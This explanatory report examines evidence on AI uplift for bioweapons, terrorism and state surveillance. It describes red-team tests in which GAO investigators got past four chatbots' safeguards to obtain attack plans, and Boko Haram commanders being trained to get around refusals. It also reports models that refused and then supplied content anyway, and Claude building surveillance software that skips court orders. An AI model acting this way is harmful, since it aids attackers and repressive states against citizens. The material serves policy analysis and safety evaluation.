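After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern of people getting further without finishing more often.

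The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the low rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have an enormous effect on novices' success, but only weak evidence against a moderate effect.

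Real attackers would also face problems that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so even the nine people who succeeded did not show they could run a whole project. But attackers could also have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

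### Would 2026 models have helped more?

The participants' records contain some clues about why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone's hands teaches more than reading instructions. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The people who used AI most did no better on the task where the researchers could compare them, and over the weeks the group grew less convinced that AI was helping. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

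Those wrong answers matter for forecasts because newer models may not give them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, 12 succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choices at the computer beforehand, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main reason for failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 31 of the 60 had carried a wrong choice into the laboratory. All 12 successes came from the 29 who had everything right on paper, a success rate of 41 per cent.

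If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate may be too high, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, it weakens the argument that tacit knowledge alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. But no novice in the trial used a 2026 model, so any estimate of how much the better advice would have helped is a guess.

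Studies without laboratory work show larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. The review says the effects may be larger because AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That gap could narrow as models get better at guiding physical work, but only another laboratory trial could show whether it has.

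Apart from Hong and colleagues' trial, laboratory evidence is scarce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two pilots from 2025. One had eight participants and showed no sign of uplift, while the other had ten and showed a trend in favour of AI. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models.

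The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of one. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, limited to planning, in which novices using Beam scored lower than novices using Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would add little to what attackers can already get. The trial does not show how much either model adds to an internet search, and no one tested the plans in a laboratory.

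### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies treat help with known weapons and help with new ones as separate dangers. For known weapons, the main fear is that a model will let a novice do what only specialists could do before. Because the knowledge already exists, a company can list the subjects to block. For new weapons, the fear is that a model will help experts make a weapon nobody has made before. Fewer people have the skills to do this, but existing vaccines and detection tests might not work against the new weapon, and a list of known dangers would not include it.

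The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, uses this distinction to set two thresholds. A model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. They had no evidence that a novice had succeeded.

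Assessments of how much AI can help experts have also become less reassuring. Anthropic says its tests clearly put its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biological questions. The lack of assurance doesn't prove that the models are dangerous, but waiting for proof would mean waiting until someone had come close to building a weapon.

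Concern about new weapons extends beyond chatbots to specialised biological models. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, has used one called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. He told the New York Times that newer versions can generate proteins that might help to fight cancer, and could also produce new toxins. Hong and colleagues' trial provides almost no evidence about this danger, because it tested beginners with general-purpose models on a well-understood process.

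### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. It believed no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In one case, a platform sold virologists access to American models. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Such work can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also show someone how to create one. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

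In the third case, a customer of an account reseller used the more capable Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to learn how removing a gene weakens a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers and other medicines in animal venoms. The other was redesigning toxins under a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

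Anthropic's safeguards did little to impede the toxin work because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. No filter can reliably detect a scientist's intentions from a technical question, and scientists may not know the full purpose of their own work. Anthropic points to the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

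The users' efforts to hide, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign, are weaker evidence than they seem, because Claude was not available where these scientists worked and they would have had to disguise their location even to use it for a cancer study. In 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions that concern it, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want American AI for sensitive work, "not of the imminence" of an AI-assisted biological threat.

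None of the five cases involved a terrorist or criminal group. Several were the work of institutions with laboratories, trained staff and official funding, which small groups lack. A government weapons programme, by contrast, could benefit from a model that only saved its experts' time.

### Why MI5 gives this danger the most weight

Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discussed AI and bioweapons in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he called AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or new bioweapons "not yet realised", but gave this form of misuse the most weight. He said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

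Asked to explain, McCallum gave two concerns, which match the companies' distinction. AI could give dangerous knowledge to unsophisticated attackers if safeguards fail, and it could generate new pathogens. He noted that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years and had not found them easy to get.

A danger can deserve the most weight without being the most likely, because expected harm depends on severity as well as probability. To use invented figures, an attack that would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. But nobody can measure so small a chance, and a tenfold error in it changes the expected toll tenfold. McCallum was judging priorities and did not estimate the probability.

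The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts and practised forecasters how laboratory results would affect the likelihood of real outbreaks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain in skill. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success by 1.4.

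## Are armed groups already using AI for bombs, drones and missiles?

Terrorists and insurgents kill mostly with guns and explosives, and increasingly with cheap drones. Many armed groups already have these weapons and people who can use them. AI that helps such a group use its weapons and people more effectively could therefore matter sooner than AI that helps a novice grow a virus.

Until 2026, most of the evidence about armed groups' use of AI came from what they and their supporters posted online, largely propaganda and recruitment material. Klepper (2025) reported in *Making nightmares into reality* that militant groups were experimenting with AI, even if they weren't sure what to do with it.

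### What former Boko Haram members described

Former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions said they had used AI in combat operations. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State network, and JAS. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, 57 interviews in all, for her study *God has helped us, and so will AI* (2026), according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. Boko Haram's insurgency, now in its 17th year, has killed more than 35,000 people.

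The fighters said foreign Islamic State operatives introduced ISWAP to AI in about 2023. The trainers brought laptops, privacy software and paid subscriptions to several AI services, and taught selected commanders how to prompt the models and get past their refusals. The fighters named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. If one company had closed their account, they could have switched to another service.

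Both factions then set up special AI units. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the units had between five and 20 people each. Dnews' *Απλώς ρώτα το Grok* reports that a former JAS commander described a unit of 23, which worked at a site with solar power. Engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers staffed these units, answered fighters' questions and trained senior commanders. The staff therefore often knew enough to ask the AI good questions and spot bad answers, which the novices in the biology trials often could not do.

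A former ISWAP commander listed three main uses of AI: learning about guns and bombs, improving surveillance, and turning ideas for attacks into plans. Others said AI had helped them operate captured weapons, study failed attacks, and learn to arm drones. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, one man told Juelich that ISWAP used to send 200 fighters on a raid and might lose 60, but learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

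In the best-known example, ISWAP asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches that the Nigerian army had dug around its bases to stop the group's motorcycle raids. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former commander had told Juelich that AI spared the group deadly trial and error, but in this case it evidently didn't, because riders still had to practise a dangerous physical skill.

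### How far the interviews can be trusted

Juelich had studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, and she says people were willing to talk because of that work and the trust it built. Her interviewees are not a random sample of the group, since they had all left it and agreed to speak to a researcher. Former members may exaggerate what they knew or play down what they did. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement ended in 2024. If so, their accounts describe models that are now at least two years old and cannot show what the group does with current ones.

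Premium Times found that much of the study relies on the interviews alone. Juelich has no forensic evidence or company records linking Boko Haram to particular accounts, and she acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims. She does not say in the study whether she asked the companies to check. The companies might be able to confirm part of the story from their logs, although users who hide their location are hard to trace to a camp in Nigeria.

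Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, got into an online forum of Islamic State supporters, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Dnews. They watched members advise one another on using AI and avoiding its restrictions. This makes the interviewees' account of organised training more plausible, but it does not confirm that Boko Haram used AI in any particular attack.

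Juelich also cautions that she cannot tell whether AI measurably improved the group's performance, though her study records that former members thought it did. Even if the group improved, AI may not have been the reason. The experienced foreign fighters who brought AI to ISWAP could teach tactics as well as software. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and foreign and homegrown expertise alongside AI. Armies have long known that a small, well-coordinated unit can do better than a crowd, and a trainer could have explained this without a chatbot.

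The interviews are therefore good evidence that an active insurgent group adopted AI for fighting, but weak evidence of how much it gained. They are even weaker evidence about other groups. Juelich infers that Islamic State has probably given its other affiliates similar training, because it shares technical skills across its network, but she calls for research to find out whether it has.

### The rocket cell in Yemen

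In a second case, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a cell in northern Yemen, which it calls GTG-87001, had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell's test firing appears to have failed.

In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a Homeland Security Newswire article that first appeared in Lawfare, Juelich writes that the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen, used Claude Code for this work "instead of a human software engineer". Anthropic does not name the group. The location makes Juelich's attribution plausible but cannot by itself show who gave the orders.

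The Nigerian fighters described asking for advice and acting on it themselves, while the Yemeni cell had an AI agent do some of the engineering. An armed group with a workshop and explosives may have few programmers, and AI could do the programming without anyone in the group learning how.

The failed test is only mildly reassuring. A rocket can fail because of its motor, sensors, construction or software, and a single failure does not show which one caused it. Engineers also expect early tests to fail and learn from them. On the other hand, Anthropic could see the cell's work with Claude but not the rocket, so its records are much better evidence of what the cell tried to do than of how close it came to succeeding.

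How much AI added depends on what the cell would have done otherwise. If it was part of the Houthi movement, it might have turned to Iran, which has supplied the Houthis with missiles and drones for years. In that case, Claude would have saved time or made the movement less dependent on Iran. Without the same help, a group with no such patron might have no guidance software at all. Anthropic says that apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in its September report involved its most capable models, so the cell was not using the best AI available.

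### The Accountability Office's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested what an attacker could get from consumer chatbots. It ran the tests without telling the companies and released its findings on 18 November. According to MeriTalk, investigators chose four widely used American services, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which a bomb causes mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO did not disclose which service produced which plan.

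Each of the four services refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point. The investigators still got past the safeguards every time and had a plan from each service in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans "largely viable". A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives in both bomb plans would detonate, GAO's Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

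The plans also had mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions a proposed date that matched no scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers that a chatbot overlooked. GAO did not test every instruction, and it assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. Walsh pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the shop for an attacker.

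Four tests are too few to estimate reliably how often the safeguards fail. If such efforts worked half the time, investigators would still succeed in all four tests about one time in sixteen ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$). GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results could not be used to rank the companies. But the tests did show that the safeguards on all four services could fail against a determined user.

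The more serious gap is that GAO did not compare the chatbots with web search. Anthropic objected that without a baseline GAO could not measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. If a second team with a search engine and no chatbot had produced equally good plans in 15 hours, the chatbots would have saved only three hours. If that team had needed three months, or had designed a bomb that the commander judged a dud, the 12-hour result would be alarming. Cybernews writes that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but GAO measured nothing that could support this.

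OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators, their outside research and GAO's own analysis had added. The investigators did use outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. An experienced investigator can fill a gap in a chatbot's answer without noticing, while an inexperienced user may not see the gap. GAO itself said that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

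One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, its model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused another third and steered the rest towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. A safeguard can fail despite a high refusal rate, because an attacker may need only a few useful answers.

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. GAO used the Claude 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. These versions were already behind the best available by the time GAO published. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and reran the requests behind them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Rerunning old requests also favors the new model, because a real attacker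 who was refused would change the request.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it considered GAO's paid American accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. This might make sense for ordinary abuse, since a paying customer is easier to identify, but the Boko Haram interviewees said that foreign trainers had bought their subscriptions for them.

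Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The companies' systems showed few signs of detecting the test. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, has promised an early hearing on AI safety.

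### How often do models refuse?

GAO showed that persistent people could get a plan, and Tech Against Terrorism measured how often models help someone who simply asks. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covers 26 ways a terrorist might want to use AI. The organisation graded 2,339 answers from 27 models. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that 57 per cent were full refusals and another 15 per cent were what the benchmark calls hedged compliance, in which the model first refused, then supplied content anyway.

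Graders judged that about a third of all the answers gave "meaningful uplift" beyond what a normal web search would easily find. These made up roughly three-quarters of the answers that were not full refusals, which were 43 per cent of the total.

The headline figures combine results from very different models. Two were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, these two would account for only about 7 of the 43 percentage points, and the other 25 models would still have failed to fully refuse about 39 per cent of the time. Averages also obscure how inconsistent a model can be. The same technical question succeeded 17 per cent of the time in one wording and 42 per cent in another.

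Unlike GAO, Tech Against Terrorism compared the answers with web search, but it relied on graders' judgement and ran no controlled trial. Graders may overrate how much a clear, confident answer would help someone who has to act on it. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, novices with AI finished the core tasks no more often than those without it. Making a bomb takes fewer delicate steps than producing a virus, so advice may lead to success more often, but nobody has measured this.

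Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, regards the results as a lower bound. The testers asked simple, single questions, and a real user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt independently had a 43 per cent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 81 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.57^3 \approx 0.81$). The true figure is likely to be lower, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse similar ones. Hadley's bound also covers only the answers models give, and the number of attacks that follow could be far smaller.

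Tech Against Terrorism funded the benchmark itself and took no money from the AI companies it tested. It built the benchmark because companies and governments had concentrated their testing on other threats. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the US government's agreements with major AI laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A request for help with an ordinary bomb or an ambush fits none of these categories, although such attacks are far more common.

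### Does AI change terrorism?

Many specialists think that talk of AI-enabled catastrophe distracts from what groups actually do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington think-tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses and that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It also quotes the complaint that many claims about AI and terrorism reflect speculative worst cases more than demonstrated use. Broekaert and Clarke write about the limits of what they call the "pandemonium narrative", although they too regard AI as a dangerous tool in jihadists' hands.

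Sceptics argue from history that terrorists tend to adopt new technology when it becomes cheap and common, and to use it for things they already do. The Boko Haram interviews mostly fit that pattern. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is more likely to make groups better at existing types of attack than to lead to new ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* calls the possibility of AI producing new methods theoretical, but describes a practical gain in researching targets.

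However, the interviews count against the narrower claim that armed groups use AI almost only for propaganda. That claim rested largely on evidence found online. Groups publish propaganda and hide their planning, so researchers who look online will find mostly propaganda even if AI is just as useful for attacks. Juelich's study is also biased, because she sought out people who knew about military uses. Neither kind of evidence can show what share of a group's AI use goes to each purpose.

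Juelich accepts that the uses she found are conventional, but argues that small gains add up. Her argument is strongest for attacks that fail through incompetence. In July 2005 four men tried to repeat the bombings that had killed 52 people in London two weeks earlier, but their main charges did not explode. A car bomb left in New York's Times Square in 2010 also failed. In both cases the attackers had motive, materials and access to the target. If an adviser had caught their mistakes, many people might have died from conventional weapons. But a chatbot can also introduce mistakes, and a plotter who trusts it may not notice them.

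A small gain matters more to a group that attacks often. Suppose an insurgent group carries out 200 attacks a year and AI raises its success rate from 30 to 33 per cent (invented figures). Nobody would notice the change in any one battle, but the group would win six more times a year. A lone attacker who tries only once would have just a three-percentage-point better chance of success. If smaller raids also meant fewer insurgent deaths, more of the group's experienced fighters would survive, and they could make the next raid more effective.

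Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI has made an armed group more effective. An army that starts losing more bases might be facing insurgents who are better advised or better armed, or it might have lost some of its best troops. Observers could therefore miss a real and growing effect of AI for years, and could easily credit AI with successes that had other causes.

Governments may also adapt more slowly than insurgents because they face more constraints, most of which exist for good reason. iAfrica's *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training* points out that a commander can try a new AI model with a laptop, an internet connection and perhaps a subscription, while a security agency needs a budget, a procurement process and legal clearance.

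Kempkey and colleagues stress that materials and organisation still limit what advice can achieve. By that reasoning, AI should help an insurgency with captured weapons, explosives and trained bomb-makers more than it helps a lone extremist with a good plan but no materials. Kempkey and colleagues add that wars enlarge the pool of people who are both radicalised and experienced in combat, and who can therefore put advice to use.

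Large-scale scenarios are still worth studying if someone can check them. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen. Boko Haram gives some reason not to dismiss such attacks. According to The Decoder, some former members told Juelich that the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties, though she found only conventional uses of AI.

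## What do repressive governments gain from foreign AI?

Mali's army has been fighting jihadists since 2012. In April 2026 an al-Qaeda affiliate and its Tuareg separatist allies began a new series of attacks on the ruling junta. *Mali's information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (Africanews, 2026) reports that the Timbuktu Institute, a think-tank in Dakar, studied how each side uses generative AI for propaganda and found that the jihadists' use was "still limited". Claude, meanwhile, did most of the engineering on a system that Mali's intelligence service got for monitoring the whole country's phones.

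Repressive governments belong on a list of threat actors alongside terrorists and extortionists because they use AI against their own citizens, including exiles who left to escape them. Most states spy on foreign ministries, but these governments also target their own people. Unlike victims of crime, who can go to the police, the victims of a security service usually have nobody to complain to.

### Watching more people with fewer staff

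Mass surveillance used to take a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in its last year, in a country of roughly 16 million. Computers made collecting information much easier, but engineers still had to build the systems and analysts still had to read what came in, often in several languages.

Anthropic found governments using Claude for surveillance and to seek informants. In China, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another user, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, spoke no Arabic but used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria in the local dialect.

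Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing who governments target. That can be true even if many more people are watched. Suppose a security service has 100 analysts who each complete files on five people a month, and AI raises that to 50 people each. The service could cover the same 500 people with ten analysts, or keep all 100 and cover 5,000. The second choice would add minor figures who were not worth an analyst's time before, but they would belong to the same groups as the old targets.

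A ruler may also want fewer staff because each analyst could leak the files, warn a friend or refuse an order.

### Lakana 360

Anthropic says a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built the Malian system, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service, ANSE. The system covers all three mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards in total, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Its features include recognising a person's voice across different SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption, inferring secret meetings and matching people against the national biometric register.

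Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. Anthropic says the consultant designed the platform to bypass that requirement. The component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number no longer requires a court order, and the system keeps its data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining or abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members.

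Claude designed and wrote software but did not analyse the dossiers. The platform uses a different language model, which runs on the service's own premises. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost Claude's help with engineering, but the platform kept running.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and no one outside the company appears to have checked it. Its records show what the consultant built, but not how well the system works or whom ANSE has used it against. PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* (2026) repeats the findings at length but includes no reply from Mali's government.

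The uplift depends on what ANSE could have done without Claude. If it could have hired a team of engineers or bought a finished system from a foreign company, Claude mainly saved money and spared the service from depending on a supplier who could refuse, raise the price or reveal the project. If Mali could do neither, ANSE would not have the platform without Claude.

### Iran's surveillance units

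Iranian units probably gained less from Claude than Mali did, because Iran already had a surveillance system. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed a central system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

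One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to build a new front end for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for finding prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. The unit also built tools to unmask people on messaging services and to find out who owned a phone number.

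A third Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combines number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers, so that the police could tell which phones were in which car. A fourth built web pages that offered tools for evading censorship but were designed to deliver malware only to visitors inside Iran. The people most likely to download such tools are those with the most to fear from the state. Anthropic saw this user develop and test the software but did not see him use Claude to run live operations, and it does not say that he worked for the government.

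Claude refused the two units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many of their requests for surveillance software. This is a dual-use problem, because hospitals, banks and secret police all need a screen that shows a person's record, and the code for it is much the same.

These users, like the rocket cell in Yemen, did this work without Anthropic's most capable models. Even if a producer kept its best model from every repressive government, an older one would be enough for it. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

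### Do surveillance exports strengthen repression?

Governments were buying AI surveillance abroad long before Claude existed. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. To find the deals, the researchers started from the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think-tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in it. They added companies from a commercial database in case Carnegie's list was biased. Software picked out possible deals and a person checked them.

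The average mature democracy among the 100 largest economies bought more surveillance AI than the average autocracy or weak democracy, 18.2 deals compared with 8.5. But mature democracies are richer and buy more of most advanced products. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. In simplified form, they measured an exporter's political bias as

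$$\text{bias} = (A_{\text{aut}} - A_{\text{dem}}) - (F_{\text{aut}} - F_{\text{dem}})$$

where $A$ is the chance that a country buys surveillance AI from that exporter and $F$ is the chance that it buys another kind of advanced product. The label "aut" covers autocracies and weak democracies, and "dem" covers mature democracies. If an exporter simply traded more with autocracies in everything, the two brackets would cancel out.

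For China the bias was 22 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 42 points, so the size is uncertain, though the direction is fairly clear. For the United States the bias was minus 1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version on Brookings' website, also called *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, found the pattern particularly in countries that had little AI investment of their own or were going through unrest.

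The best evidence about motive is that autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years with more protests and other political conflict. They did not buy more of China's other advanced products in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. Purchases of surveillance AI also did not rise before the unrest, which supports the view that unrest led governments to buy.

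It is much less certain whether the purchases then made repression worse. Beraja and colleagues found that the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, measured by factors such as whether the opposition could stand for election and whether the media were biased. But a ruler who fears unrest might buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and might have harassed it just as much without the cameras. To isolate the effect of the purchases, researchers would need to compare buyers with similar governments that faced similar unrest but could not buy the technology.

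The data also include only deals that companies announced or the press reported, mostly for facial recognition. Among the roughly 5 per cent of deals with a known value, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million. Lakana 360 would not have appeared in the data, because the consultant had a Claude subscription, which nobody announces. ANSE still needed equipment and access to the phone networks, but it did not need to buy the finished software from a foreign company. If more governments build their own systems this way, researchers will learn less and less about how surveillance spreads from the trade they can count.

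### Abuse or law enforcement?

Anthropic treats all of these cases as misuse because its policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and the use of Claude to violate civil liberties and human rights. AfriqueITNews' editorial *Le Mali a utilisé l’IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026) warns of a "cyber-dictatorship" in its discussion of Lakana 360. Read literally, though, Anthropic's ban on non-consensual surveillance would also cover a judge-approved wiretap on a murder suspect, since suspects aren't asked for their consent.

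Mali's government could say that it is at war, that insurgents use phones, and that a foreign company should not decide how a sovereign state protects itself. Some officials see information as part of that war. Fousseynou Ouattara, a senior member of the security committee in Mali's transitional legislature, argued in an interview for *Désinformation et terrorisme*, a podcast from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that disinformation, manipulated images and AI had accompanied the April attacks (Bakhit, 2026). An official who sees hostile reporting as part of an attack has a reason to monitor journalists, though Ouattara was not defending Lakana 360.

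The security argument is strong for watching known suspects but much weaker for screening everyone. Suppose insurgents use 5,000 of the 25 million SIM cards, and a system flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest (invented figures). It would flag 4,500 insurgents' cards and about 250,000 belonging to other people, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right. Police who had to investigate every flag would be overwhelmed, but a government that mainly wants to frighten its critics has less reason to care about the errors.

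Investigators who need a court order have to name a suspect and give a reason, which pushes them towards the first kind of surveillance. The court-order requirement that Lakana 360 dropped came from Mali's own law. Sovereignty gives a state the right to make its laws, but it is a poor defence of an agency that evades them. The junta could change the law.

Chinese users told Claude to use official terms, such as "evil cult" for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and "illegal separatist administration" for the Tibetan administration in exile. A police academy student, whom Anthropic links to a municipal cyber police unit, used Claude for what the Chinese state calls "stability maintenance". The student picked out ten private citizens for coercive questioning, close monitoring or interception before they could petition the authorities. The people involved presumably saw this as routine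 police work.

### Democracies buy similar tools

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It finds that all six had features that can enable repression, such as linked government databases and safeguards that users could ignore. Authorities or vendors explicitly justified four of them as public safety or law enforcement measures. Russia presented its system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay on the Moscow metro, but by 2022 it had led to 141 people being detained for taking part in protests.

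The six systems are not necessarily equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later research. Such restraints mattered in Amsterdam, which scrapped SlimmeCheck, its system for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias. However, officials formally shut down none of the other five, and the American and British systems are still expanding.

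In Mali, an agency can look people up without a court order. The closest American parallel is the purchase of location data without a warrant. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* describes a commercial product that draws on records from up to 500 million mobile devices worldwide. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, has a contract to use it. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress asked for an inquiry into how ICE and other agencies buy such data on Americans without a warrant. In the United States, however, elected politicians can object to the practice in public and perhaps stop it.

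Anthropic has also clashed with its own government. In late February 2026 the US Department of War labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and began to remove Claude from its systems. *Anthropic's warning shot about surveillance demands attention* (Chakravorty, 2026) treats the episode as a warning about how much AI allows a state to watch its citizens.

### Who counts as a malicious actor?

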